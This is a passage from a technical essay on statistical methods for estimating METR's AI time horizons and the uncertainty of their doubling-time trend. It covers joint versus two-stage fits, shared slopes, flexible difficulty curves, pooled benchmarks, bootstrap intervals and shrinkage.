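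Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, has since extended Moss's approach to account for errors in human times, using METR's data on individual human attempts. Large errors were more common than the usual lognormal distribution implies, so a distribution with heavier tails fitted better. The Weibull distribution, which Moss had suggested trying, fitted worst. Raising the assumed error in experts' estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 natural-log units barely changed the results. This is a useful check on that prior, but it does not test the priors for the trend.

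Barry has also built a Bayesian version of METR's calculation. It handles measured and estimated human times separately, and defines a horizon only in terms of tasks with measured times. Its 50% horizons are often somewhat higher than METR's. Barry described it in comments on Moss's post while still preparing a write-up, and didn't say whether it includes release dates. In March, METR still listed a fully Bayesian approach among the changes it had not explored.

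### The assumed shape of the trend

In a joint model, the assumed shape of the trend can affect the estimated horizons, but it affects forecasts much more. Moss tried four shapes, which fitted the results about equally well but gave very different dates for reaching long horizons.

The equal fit is limited evidence about the trend's shape. Moss compared the shapes with a leave-one-out score, which normally measures how well a fit predicts one result from all the others. When one result is left out, the AI model's other results still show how able it is, and its deviation w_m makes up for any error in the trend. A badly wrong trend could therefore score almost as well as the right one. A more demanding test would leave out all results from the newest AI models and predict them from the models' release dates.

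Merging the two task suites gives a longer period over which to test the shape of the trend. Moss saw a bend in the merged data but didn't fit a trend with a break in it, partly because the Stan programs take so long to run. Korenblit fitted one and found a break in early 2024, after which the slope was more than seven times as steep. When Korenblit combined the versions to get the best predictions, the one with a break received 64% of the weight and the straight line most of the rest. Korenblit calls this a lean toward the break rather than a clear win.

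Ge and colleagues put release dates inside METR's success curve in a different way. They used 15 frontier AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and made the horizon the product of two parts that each depend on release date, one for the underlying AI model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning. They tried S-curves, exponentials and flexible curves for the two parts, fitted them in Stan and stated their priors. The S-curves came closest to METR's horizons. But they compared the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, so the result depended largely on the few longest horizons.

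Ge and colleagues' equations have no task scatter and no trend scatter. Two reasoning models released on the same day must therefore have the same horizon, and the fitted curves have to bend to follow AI models that are merely better or worse than the trend. The S-curve for the underlying AI models passed its steepest point in November 2024, and the S-curve for reasoning was projected to reach its steepest point in June 2026, with a plateau to follow. Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm prediction, to show how fragile the forecasts were. The plateau did not arrive, and the latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, is shorter than the one Moss estimated in February.

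## The case for pooling the data but leaving release dates out

In Ge and colleagues' equations, and to a lesser extent in Moss's, the assumed trend influences the horizon estimates it is supposed to summarize. METR fits each AI model separately, which avoids this problem but does not use the other models' results to learn about the tasks. The intermediate procedure pools the results, then fits the trend.

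### One curve slope for every AI model

Alex Barry's March review for METR took a small step in this direction. METR had just corrected its regularization mistake, a penalty that pulled every AI model's curve slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that success doesn't depend on task length at all, so there was no good reason to pull towards it. Barry thought it could make more sense to pull the slopes towards their average. One way to do this is to maximize

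total log-likelihood − λ Σ (β_m − β̄)²

where β_m is the slope for AI model m, β̄ is the average slope and λ is the strength of the pull. With λ at zero, this is METR's usual fit. As λ grows, the slopes get closer together until all the AI models share one.

Barry chose the strength of the pull with the test described earlier, which predicts an AI model's results on a task family from a fit that excludes those results. With 20 AI models and 80 families, that means about 1,600 predictions. Barry left out whole families because tasks in the same family can be so similar that the results on one reveal the results on another.

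The success of the single slope means that the differences between the AI models' true slopes are too small, compared with the noise in estimating them, to be worth including. It doesn't prove that the true slopes are equal. Suppose the true slopes typically differ from their average by 0.05, and the typical error in estimating one is 0.15. The best estimate of an AI model's slope then gives its own fitted slope a weight of 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.15²), or 10%, and the average slope the other 90%, so using the average alone would lose very little accuracy.

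A shared slope also removes an oddity of METR's separate curves. For any given β, the best-fitting horizon is the one for which

Σ wS = Σ wp

where S is the AI model's pass rate on a task, p is the predicted rate and w is the task's weight. The horizon therefore depends only on the AI model's weighted total of passes, like the mark in an exam. Turning a failure into a pass raises the total and so raises the horizon. With separate slopes, it can do the opposite, as it did when Barry replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks with successes. METR had already noted in January that doing better on hard tasks can lower an AI model's 80% horizon.

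The drawback is that a total doesn't show which tasks the AI model passed. If an eight-hour task and a one-minute task have equal weights, passing only the first gives the same horizon as passing only the second. A shared slope also makes every AI model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth on Barry's figures, so this fit cannot show whether some AI models are more consistent than others of similar ability. METR kept a separate curve for each AI model on its public page of horizons for version 1.1.

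### A flexible curve from human time to difficulty

Barry's shared-slope fit still assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their reanalysis. Their simpler statistical model, Model 1, keeps the shared slope but replaces the log human time x with f(x), a flexible curve that can bend but never falls. Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty:

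log-odds of success = β(θ_m − d_i)

d_i = f(x_i) + c_F + ε_i

As in Moss's equations, θ_m is the AI model's ability and d_i is the task's difficulty. The curve f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Nguyen and Fithian set f equal to x for the shortest and longest tasks, so difficulty is measured roughly in doublings of human time. The data determine the curve's shape between those two lengths.

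The family effect c_F is the same for every task in a family. If AI models do badly at every level of symbolic_regression, another of METR's task families, the fit can attribute this to the family rather than to each level separately. The family effect replaces METR's square-root weights. The last term, ε_i, is the task's own deviation. Both c_F and ε_i are random effects, and their spreads can change with task length, so tasks of a few seconds may vary more or less in difficulty than tasks of several hours.

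Model 2 also includes the correlation between repeated runs that Moss's joint model lacks. The equations above give a typical pass rate for an AI model on a task. Model 2 draws the actual pass rate from a beta distribution, a bell-like or U-shaped distribution between 0 and 1, centered on the typical rate. The runs then pass or fail independently at the actual rate. This creates a correlation ρ between runs, and n runs carry as much information about the typical rate as

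n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If ρ were 0.5, six runs would count as only 1.7. Barry had used the same distribution in one of the alternative curves, with the equivalent of ρ = 0.1, at which six runs count as four. Nguyen and Fithian estimate ρ from the data instead.

The difficulties are unknown, and so are the abilities, the curve f, the spreads and ρ. Nguyen and Fithian estimate them by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

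1. Start with provisional values for the abilities, the curve, the spreads and ρ. For each task, use every AI model's results to calculate how probable each possible difficulty is.
2. Find the abilities, curve, spreads and ρ that fit best on average over those probable difficulties. Go back to the first step with these new values, and stop when they barely change.

Suppose nearly every AI model fails a task that takes humans only five minutes. The first step assigns the task a high difficulty, so failing it lowers an AI model's estimated ability only a little in the second step.

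An AI model's horizon is then the human time at which the average difficulty equals the model's ability, or h = f⁻¹(θ_m). Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only to plot the horizons.

### Predictions on held-out families

To test these statistical models, Nguyen and Fithian again left out a fifth of the task families at a time, removing every AI model's results on them. This is stricter than Barry's test. When Barry left out GPT-5's results on a family, the other AI models' results on it could still affect the shared slope.

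They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting tasks and families. Two of the scores, squared error and a logarithmic score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, are versions of Barry's. The other two test the horizons directly. The score for the 50% horizon counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer tasks. The score for the 80% horizon counts a failure on a shorter task four times as much as a success on a longer one, because successes should be four times as common as failures at the horizon.

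Models 1 and 2 both did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 combinations. Because all the combinations use the same runs, this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most AI models, the differences were too uncertain to tell which fit was better, and for the strongest ones, the three fitted curves were nearly identical. The flexible curve is therefore a good reason to revise the middle of METR's chart, but not its recent end, where the choice between separate and shared slopes matters more.

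The improvement is in the middle because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A simplified version of the curve shows how much this can matter. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 per doubling of human time in that range and by about 1.27 per doubling everywhere else, so that it still equals x at both ends of the curve. Two AI models with abilities of 2.9 and 3.3 would then have horizons of 2 and 30 minutes, compared with about 7 and 10 minutes if difficulty rose in a straight line. Outside the flat range, the same gain in ability would lengthen a horizon by only about 24%.

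A horizon in this range is therefore hard to measure even when the AI model's ability is easy to measure. In the simplified example, an error of 0.1 in ability changes the horizon by a factor of two. In the actual data, some of Model 2's horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting ability when it is unclear what a horizon means.

### Abilities that match METR's horizons

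To compare the abilities with METR's horizons, Nguyen and Fithian converted each frontier AI model's ability to minutes by fitting a straight line to METR's log horizons. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the log horizons (R² = 0.996). If the horizons were spread evenly over 12 doublings, the typical gap between the converted abilities and METR's horizons would be about 0.2 doublings, or 16%. That is far smaller than the uncertainty about a horizon like that of Claude Opus 4.6.

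Some of this agreement is expected. With a shared slope, an AI model's horizon depends on its weighted total of passes, and its ability in Model 2 also rises with its results across the whole suite, so the two measures should rank AI models in much the same order. The nearly equal gaps between AI models are more informative. Nguyen and Fithian attribute them to the flat stretch covering a limited part of the suite, while results on every task help determine ability. They add that the gaps would not have matched if f had been further from a straight line.

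The two-stage procedure fits separate curves, uses square-root weights and treats runs as independent. These choices are all questionable, but for frontier AI models they give almost the same relative abilities as a much more careful fit. A line through METR's horizons is therefore very close to a line through the abilities, which supports using the procedure to measure progress.

This is a bigger problem for interpreting horizons in minutes. If Nguyen and Fithian's curve is right, an AI model with a reported horizon of 7 minutes may not pass half of all 7-minute tasks.

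The match also cannot confirm METR's doubling time, because one of the two constants in the conversion formula rescales the abilities to fit METR's horizons. If the abilities implied a trend twice as steep, that constant would remove the difference and R² would be just as high. Only the relationship between human time and difficulty can determine how many doublings a given gain in ability corresponds to.

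### Difficulty first, human time afterwards

Model 2 estimates difficulty and its relationship to human time together. Nguyen and Fithian also tried estimating abilities and difficulties without human times, then fitting f to the difficulties. This predicted nearly as well as Models 1 and 2. BRIDGE, a method Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, does the same two steps in the same order, so it can use benchmarks on which nobody has timed humans.

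Liu and colleagues combined METR's first suite with four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues from GitHub) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). They counted an AI model as passing a METR task if at least half of its runs succeeded. This avoids the problem of correlated runs but treats three passes in six the same as six in six. They then used the same two-parameter formula as Moss to estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty and discrimination for each task, without using release dates or human times.

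Next, they fitted a straight line from difficulty to log human time on METR's tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times the human time. On Cybench, the line's predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human times for 92% of tasks, but they explained only 45% of the variation in those times.

To estimate the trend, Liu and colleagues took the AI model with the highest estimated ability in each two-month release window, used the line to convert that ability into a horizon, and regressed the log horizons on release date. This is METR's second stage with different horizons, and it gave a doubling time of about six months. Taking the highest estimate favors AI models whose abilities were overestimated by chance, especially in windows with many releases. If later windows have more AI models, the trend will look slightly too steep.

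Liu and colleagues predict human time from difficulty, which has the opposite effect and makes the doubling time longer. This is sensible for filling in missing times, but a time horizon depends on how hard tasks of a given length are, which requires predicting difficulty from human time, as Nguyen and Fithian do. The two regressions give different lines whenever the points are scattered. With an R² of 0.81, Liu and colleagues' line assigns 19% fewer doublings to each unit of ability than the reverse regression would. Errors in human times bias the reverse regression toward a shorter doubling time, so the best conversion is probably somewhere between the two.

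Pooling several benchmarks also requires AI models that have attempted more than one of them. Only six AI models in Liu and colleagues' data, the latest of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 attempted none of METR's tasks, so its horizon in minutes depends on indirect comparisons through those six. To test the effect of missing data, Liu and colleagues deleted results at random. Even with 70% deleted, the ranking of abilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the original. But the real gaps aren't random, because newer AI models have no results on METR's tasks. A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee that the estimated differences in ability between old and new AI models are stable.

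Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, pooled even more widely, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Their method, also used for Epoch AI's capabilities index, estimates one difficulty for each benchmark rather than one for every task. Frontier capability rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year, even though the model was fitted without release dates. The result is evidence of steady growth in ability that doesn't rely on METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence about time horizons, because Ho and colleagues converted capability into minutes by regressing METR's published horizons on it. Any error in the units of METR's horizons therefore also affects their estimates.

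### The regression that is still needed

Kuha and Bakk (2023), in *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, give a general argument for keeping dates out of the first step. In a joint fit, changing the assumed relationship between ability and other variables also changes the estimates of ability, and so in effect what "ability" means. They call this "interpretational confounding", an older term. For example, in a joint model of METR's data, replacing a straight trend with one that bends in 2024 would change some horizon estimates without any new task results.

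For most AI models this change would be small, because they have over a thousand runs each and the trend adds little information. Kuha and Bakk also expect the problem to be milder for continuous quantities like ability than for sorting people into classes. It matters most for models near the limit of the task suite, whose runs give little evidence of how far their horizons extend beyond it. These are also the models people most want to use to check whether the trend is changing.

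Because these pooled procedures leave out release dates, however, someone still has to fit a trend line to the horizon or ability estimated for each AI model. If they treat those estimates as exact, pooling has improved the horizons but left METR's second-stage problem in place. Nguyen and Fithian provide better point estimates but no new trend. Liu and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of their trend by resampling the frontier AI models, without refitting the task difficulties or the line relating difficulty to human time.

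Bayesian statisticians have a method for this situation called cutting feedback. As *Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference* (2022) explains, it passes uncertainty from the first part of an analysis to the second but doesn't let the second part change the first. For time horizons, an analyst would fit the pooled data without dates, draw many sets of horizons from that fit, fit a trend to each set and combine the results. This would keep a wrong assumption about the trend from distorting the horizons, but the analyst would also lose the help that a correct assumption could give with badly measured AI models.

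Kuha and Bakk's own procedure fits the trend directly to the passes and failures, without point estimates of ability. An analyst would first estimate the curve slope and the task difficulties without dates, then hold them fixed while fitting the trend, treating AI models' abilities as draws around the line. In Kuha and Bakk's simulations, this kind of estimate performed about as well as a joint fit. But the fixed values also contain errors, and ignoring them makes the trend look too certain. Di Mari and Kuha (2025), in *Estimating the variance-covariance matrix of two-step estimates of latent variable models*, account for these errors by drawing many plausible sets of first-step values and refitting the second step with each. For time horizons, the variance of the trend slope b would be the usual variance from a single fit plus the variance of b across the refits. The theory behind this method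 is for large samples, and 26 AI models is a small sample.

Pooling also makes the errors in different horizons more correlated, because every horizon depends on the same β and f. If the fitted curve is too flat between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons near the bottom of that range will be too short and those near the top too long, so the trend will look too steep as AI models pass through the range. An ordinary regression treats these errors as independent, so its standard error for b can be wrong even when each horizon's margin of error is right.

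## How uncertainty reaches the trend

An AI model's estimated horizon can be above the trend line because the AI model really is better than others of its date, or because METR's tasks happened to suit it. Write z for an AI model's release date, in years from the average release date of the AI models in the line. The estimated log horizon is then

ĥ_m = a + b·z_m + u_m + e_m

where a is the height of the line at the average date, b is the trend slope, and u_m is the real gap from the joint model, with typical size τ. The new term e_m is the measurement error, the gap between the estimated and the true log horizon, and its typical size is s. METR's 95% intervals have historically reached a factor of about 2 in each direction, which makes s about half a doubling.

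Whether errors of that size matter for the doubling time depends on how they line up with release dates.

### The variance of the slope

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the horizons:

b̂ = Σ z_m ĥ_m / Z, where Z = Σ z_m²

Substituting the first equation into this one removes a, because the z's add up to zero, and leaves

b̂ = b + Σ z_m (u_m + e_m) / Z

An error of one doubling in a single horizon therefore changes the slope by z_m/Z. GPT-2 came out about 4.4 years before the average date of the 12 frontier AI models in the original study, and Z for that study is about 43, so each doubling of error in GPT-2's horizon changes the slope by about 0.1 doublings per year. METR argues in its January note on the limits of time horizons that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds, because the slope comes out much the same. By this calculation, the doubling time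 would be about 186 days with a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 214 days with 3 seconds. The difference is noticeable but well inside the published interval.

If the real gaps u_m are independent of each other and of the measurement errors, the variance of the slope is

Var(b̂) = τ²/Z + (1/Z²) Σ_m Σ_n z_m z_n Cov(e_m, e_n)

The double sum covers every pair of AI models, including each one paired with itself. When the measurement errors are independent and equally large, only the self-pairs contribute, and the formula simplifies to (τ² + s²)/Z. A positive correlation between the errors of two AI models makes the slope less certain if their dates are on the same side of the average date, because their z's then have the same sign, and more certain if their dates are on opposite sides.

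### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

It helps to split each measurement error into parts:

e_m = C + T·z_m + I_m

C is an error common to all the AI models. T is an error that grows steadily with release date, in doublings a year, and I_m is specific to one AI model. Putting this into the formula for b̂ removes C completely, for the same reason that a dropped out. T passes straight into the slope. If the three parts are independent of each other, the variance becomes

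Var(b̂) = (τ² + s_I²)/Z + s_T²

where s_I and s_T are the typical sizes of I and T.

Suppose five AI models came out half a year apart, the true slope is 3 doublings a year (a doubling time of 4 months), and the trend scatter is zero. The release dates z, in years from their mean, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the sum of their squares, Z, is 2.5. An independent error of 0.5 doublings in each model's horizon gives the slope a standard error of 0.5/√2.5, or 0.32, and a 95% range of 2.4 to 3.6 doublings a year.

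| Measurement error | Standard error of slope | 95% range of doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5 doublings | 0.32 | 3.3–5.0 months |
| The same, plus a common error of 1 doubling | 0.32 | 3.3–5.0 months |
| The same, with the common error wrongly treated as independent | 0.71 | 2.7–7.4 months |
| Independent, 0.5 doublings, plus a tilt of 0.3 doublings a year | 0.44 | 3.1–5.6 months |

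The common error is twice as large as the independent error but does not affect the slope. An analyst who mistakes it for independent error gets a range nearly three times as wide. The tilt looks small next to the common error because it adds up to only 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5, between the oldest and newest AI models over the example's two years.

Adding more AI models doesn't reduce the tilt. With nine models spread over the same two years, the independent part of the standard error would fall from 0.32 to 0.26, but the total would fall only from 0.44 to 0.40. Even with an unlimited number of models, the range for the doubling time would be about 3.3 to 5.0 months.

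Errors in the human times can shift all the horizons together or tilt the trend. ErnestScribbler tested an error as large as the typical difference between people, in the same direction on every task. It moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, while doubling times stayed within 10% in all the variations, so it is nearly a pure common error. ErnestScribbler had no data to test another possible bias, which would produce a tilt. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true trend is steeper than the estimated one.

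Forecasts also depend much more on the trend's slope than on its level. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, at a doubling time of 218 days, horizons would take about 4.8 years to grow from o1's 39 minutes to one working month. That date would be 0.6 years later if the true horizons were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

### How far METR's errors are shared

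Kwa and colleagues describe the errors in different horizons as highly correlated, because an easy draw of tasks lengthens every AI model's horizon. This is their reason for being more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. The argument is correct for a common error. Their evidence is the average correlation of 0.38 between AI models' deviations from the success rates that task length predicts. (The success rates themselves correlate at about 0.73, but much of that is simply because every AI model does worse on longer tasks.)

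If every pair of horizons had errors with the same correlation ρ, the common part of the error would have variance ρs² and the independent part (1 − ρ)s². Only the independent part would affect the slope, so measurement error would contribute (1 − ρ)s²/Z to the slope's variance. At ρ = 0.38, the standard error would be only 21% lower than with independent errors, and the range in the example would narrow from 3.3–5.0 months to 3.4–4.8.

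The 0.38 figure is also a rough guide to ρ. Kwa and colleagues divide each deviation by the predicted success rate, so surprising successes on long tasks have a large effect on the figure. If an AI model's predicted success rate on a task is 2%, it scores 24 if it passes half its runs and −1 if it fails them all.

A bigger problem is that the correlation is unlikely to be the same for every pair of AI models. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes depends mostly on tasks that take minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of over 5 hours depends mostly on tasks that take hours. AI models released close together have similar horizons, so their estimates depend on the same tasks and probably share more of their errors. In the example, suppose the two oldest AI models have the same error as each other, as do the two newest, and everything else is independent. The range is then 3.1 to 5.5 months,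 which is wider than if all the errors were independent, even though no correlation is negative.

The likely size of the tilt can be estimated roughly from the number of tasks. In Moss's joint model the task scatter is about 2.2 doublings, so the average deviation of 20 independently chosen tasks is typically about 2.2/√20, or 0.49 doublings. This is close to the measurement error in METR's horizons. If the oldest and newest horizons depended on separate groups of 20 tasks, the error in the difference between them would typically be 0.7 doublings. Over two years, that is a tilt of 0.35 doublings a year, which is slightly more than in the example and could be reduced only by adding tasks.

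METR's change of task suite in January 2026 provides a real case. The release note for version 1.1 gives old and new horizons for seven AI models, in minutes:

| AI model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
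| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

The average change is almost zero (−0.06), so the new suite is neither easier nor harder overall. But the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. A line fitted to the changes rises by 0.55 doublings a year, and the models typically deviate from it by about 0.4 doublings. The shared change was therefore almost entirely a tilt, larger than the one in the example. METR also attributes the faster trend to these opposite movements. Because METR removed or repaired faulty tasks, some of the tilt may be a correction rather than the chance variation that a new draw of equally good tasks would produce.

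Some errors affect only one AI model's horizon. In the March review, METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, which excludes 34 of the 228 tasks. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, or 0.74 doublings. The main cause was the five RE-Bench research problems. On each of four of them, Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 had passed no more than half. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimization problem. An error like this would be independent of errors in other models' horizons, but it would still affect the trend if it occurred in the newest model's horizon. In the five-model example, lowering the last horizon by 0.74 doublings would lower the slope by 0.3 doublings per year and lengthen the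 doubling time from 4.0 to 4.4 months.

### What each interval covers

Regression software calculates the slope's standard error from how far the points are from the fitted line. This standard error captures the combined effect of the trend scatter and the independent measurement error. It cannot capture a tilt, because adding T·z_m to every horizon changes the slope by T but doesn't change any point's distance from the fitted line.

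The task bootstrap keeps the list of AI models fixed, so its interval leaves out a different source of uncertainty, the trend scatter. If OpenAI or Anthropic had happened to release somewhat better or worse models on the same dates, the slope would have been different.

The joint posterior includes both, provided the equations describe them properly.

| Source of error in the slope | Regression standard error | Task bootstrap | Joint posterior |
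|---|---|---|---|
| Trend scatter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chance results in the runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One AI model's unusual strengths on particular tasks | Yes | Yes | Only with an extra term |
| Tilt from the choice of tasks | No | Yes, if the AI models share each redraw | Yes |
| Consistent error in the human times of long tasks | No | No | Only with an extra term |

A common error doesn't appear in the table because it has no effect on the slope.

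The original trend line is fitted to 12 points and explains 96% of the variance, so its slope has a standard error of about 6.5%, or 0.11 doublings a year. With the usual allowance for having only 12 points, the regression gives a 95% range of about 181 to 242 days for the doubling time. The published bootstrap interval is 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.17 doublings a year. The similar widths are a coincidence, since the two intervals mostly account for different sources of uncertainty.

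Combining them is a familiar problem in medical statistics, where researchers regress the results of separate trials on some feature of the trials. Each trial's result is an estimate with its own error, and the true effects also differ between trials. The usual method, meta-regression, estimates the variance of the true effects around the line by subtracting the known measurement variance from the total variance. In METR's trend, the typical distance from the line is about 0.75 doublings. If independent measurement error accounts for 0.4 to 0.5 of that, subtracting the squares leaves a trend scatter of about 0.6. This scatter contributes 0.6/√43, or 0.09, to the standard error of the slope, so the combined standard error is √(0.17² + 0.09²), or about 0.2. The bootstrap interval for the long-run trend is therefore only somewhat too narrow. The trend scatter matters more over short periods,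 for which Z is small.

Kwa and colleagues also ran separate bootstraps over tasks, runs and AI models, with 10,000 redraws each, to see how each source affects the forecast date of a one-month horizon. Only the bootstrap over AI models reflects the trend scatter, but it is crude with so few AI models. When 12 are redrawn with replacement, GPT-2 is missing from 35% of the redraws, and the line is then fitted to a shorter period than the real data cover.

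All these calculations treat the real gaps u_m as independent. That may be optimistic, because a developer often builds one AI model on the last, and its models can stay above the trend for several releases. Positive correlations between neighboring gaps make the slope less certain, as they do with measurement errors.

Moss's joint posterior is narrower than METR's bootstrap interval, although one would expect it to be wider because it adds the trend scatter. Its standard error is 0.23 doublings a year, compared with 0.29 for METR's trend since 2023 on version 1.1. The two use somewhat different AI models, which may explain part of this. But Moss's equations also treat all 228 tasks as independent draws, whereas METR redraws whole families. If every task in a family had the same deviation, the 79 families would contain only 79 independent deviations, and the part of the standard error that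 comes from the tasks would be about 1.7 times as large. In fact, tasks in a family share some but not all of their deviation, and adding a family effect like the one in Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 would make it possible to estimate how much.

### Shared and separate redraws

The bootstrap correctly treats errors that the AI models share only if each redraw gives all the models the same tasks. METR's descriptions of its procedure seem to conflict on whether this happens. Kwa and colleagues' argument about the slope relies on shared errors, but METR's March review describes the resampling as "done independently for each LLM".

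Whether the AI models share a redraw matters a great deal for the trend, but not for the interval around one AI model's horizon, which involves no other AI model. Suppose one redraw contains unusually easy long tasks. If all the AI models share it, the newest horizons rise together and the line tilts, as it should. If each AI model has its own redraw, an easy draw for GPT-5 may coincide with a hard one for Claude Opus 4.5, and much of the tilt averages out. Errors that shift all the horizons equally should cancel, but separate redraws turn them into independent errors that widen the interval. Separate redraws can therefore make the trend's interval too narrow if the shared errors mostly tilt the line, or too wide if they mostly shift it.

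A rough calculation suggests that version 1.1's published interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, is wider than separate redraws would produce. The version has 11 frontier AI models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and their release dates make Z about 6. The individual intervals in METR's release note correspond to measurement errors between 0.37 and 0.57 doublings. With separate redraws, these errors would give a standard error of about 0.22 for the slope and an interval of about 114 to 154 days for the doubling time. Even if every model had the largest of these errors, the interval would be only about 112 to 157 days.

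So the trend interval probably comes from shared redraws, and the March review probably describes the intervals for individual horizons, its main subject. This also fits the January note, where METR observes that error bars for comparisons between AI models are a bit smaller because the models' performance is correlated. The evidence is indirect, since the calculation assumes roughly normal errors and the intervals differ only modestly.

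If this reading is right, it also weakens Kwa and colleagues' argument for the period since 2023. If shared errors mostly shifted the line, the published interval would be narrower than the one from separate redraws, but it is wider. The correlations between AI models of similar dates seem to outweigh those between old and new ones. In practice, the slope is still easier to measure than a single horizon, because the horizons doubled more than six times over the period and an error of half a doubling is small by comparison.

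### The same tasks or new ones

METR's intervals include the variation that would come from using an entirely new set of tasks. Someone who only wants to know how fast AI models improved on these 228 tasks can ignore that variation, which leaves random differences between runs as the only measurement error.

METR's switch from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, shows roughly how large that chance error is. To compare the two, METR measured five AI models on the first suite's tasks with each system:

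| AI model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The typical difference is 0.36 doublings. Both measurements contribute to the difference, so the error in one is about 0.36/√2, or 0.26 doublings. This is probably higher than the error from chance alone, because GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, which suggests that the software had some effect. When METR repeated the comparison with three AI models on the new tasks, the horizons were nearly identical.

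Even an error of 0.26 is only about half of the total measurement error, or about a quarter of its variance. The rest comes from the choice of tasks. This fits GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, where it mostly succeeds on every run of a task or on none. Repeating the runs would therefore change little, while using different tasks could change the results a lot. With an error of 0.26 and the same 11 AI models, the doubling time since 2023 on version 1.1 would have a 95% range of about 122 to 141 days, compared with the published 107 to 161.

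The narrower range is the right one for comparing two analyses of the same data, because the choice of tasks affects both alike. Two procedures could give doubling times that differ by 20 days, each inside the other's published interval, and still support different conclusions about what the data show. Forecasts of how AI will do on other software work are at least as uncertain as the wider range implies.

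It is a minimum because the bootstrap can only redraw tasks that METR already has. No redraw can contain a kind of work that the suite lacks, or a 40-hour task, since METR notes that none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. The bootstrap also assumes that the old and new suites come from the same population, and the change of suites casts doubt on this. Two separate draws from one population would typically give slopes since 2023 that differ by about 0.4 doublings a year. Because the two suites overlap, the expected difference is roughly 0.2. The actual difference was 0.6, nearly three times as large, which supports METR's explanation that the mix of difficulties changed.

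## What happens to poorly measured AI models

METR measures some AI models much more precisely than others. On version 1.1 of the task suite, METR's 95% intervals imply a measurement error s of about 0.4 doublings for o3 and about 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two-stage procedure fits the trend to both horizon estimates without adjusting them. A joint model pulls both estimates towards the trend line, and it pulls Opus 4.6's much more strongly.

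### Shrinkage towards the trend

Let L be the log horizon that the trend line predicts for an AI model's release date. The AI model's true log horizon h typically differs from L by the trend scatter τ, and its measured log horizon ĥ typically differs from h by s. If both differences follow bell curves, the probability of each possible h is proportional to

exp[−(h − L)²/(2τ²) − (ĥ − h)²/(2s²)]

At the most probable h, the derivative of the exponent is zero, so (h − L)/τ² = (ĥ − h)/s². Solving for h gives

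h = L + w(ĥ − L), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The new estimate is a weighted average of the trend's prediction and the AI model's own measurement, with weight w on the measurement. Its standard error is s√w.

Suppose an AI model has a measured horizon of 12 hours when the trend predicts 6 hours, a gap of one doubling, and the trend scatter is 0.4 doublings:

| Measurement error s | Weight w | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
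|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 doublings | 0.20 | 6.9 hours | 4.2–11.2 hours |
| 0.3 doublings | 0.64 | 9.3 hours | 6.7–13.0 hours |

With the larger error, the range doesn't include the measured 12 hours. This is reasonable if the equations are right. AI models rarely differ from the trend by a doubling when τ is 0.4, but measurements with an s of 0.8 are often wrong by that much, so most of the gap is probably measurement error. Over many such AI models, shrinkage would reduce the typical error from 0.8 doublings to 0.36.

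The result depends heavily on the trend scatter τ, which the fit estimates from only a dozen or two AI models. With s still at 0.8, a τ of 0.2 would give 6.2 hours, and a τ of 0.6, roughly the value for METR's long-run trend, would give 7.7 hours. The formula also treats the trend line as known, whereas a joint fit estimates the line along with the time horizons, partly from the AI model in question.

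### Shrinkage towards a common average

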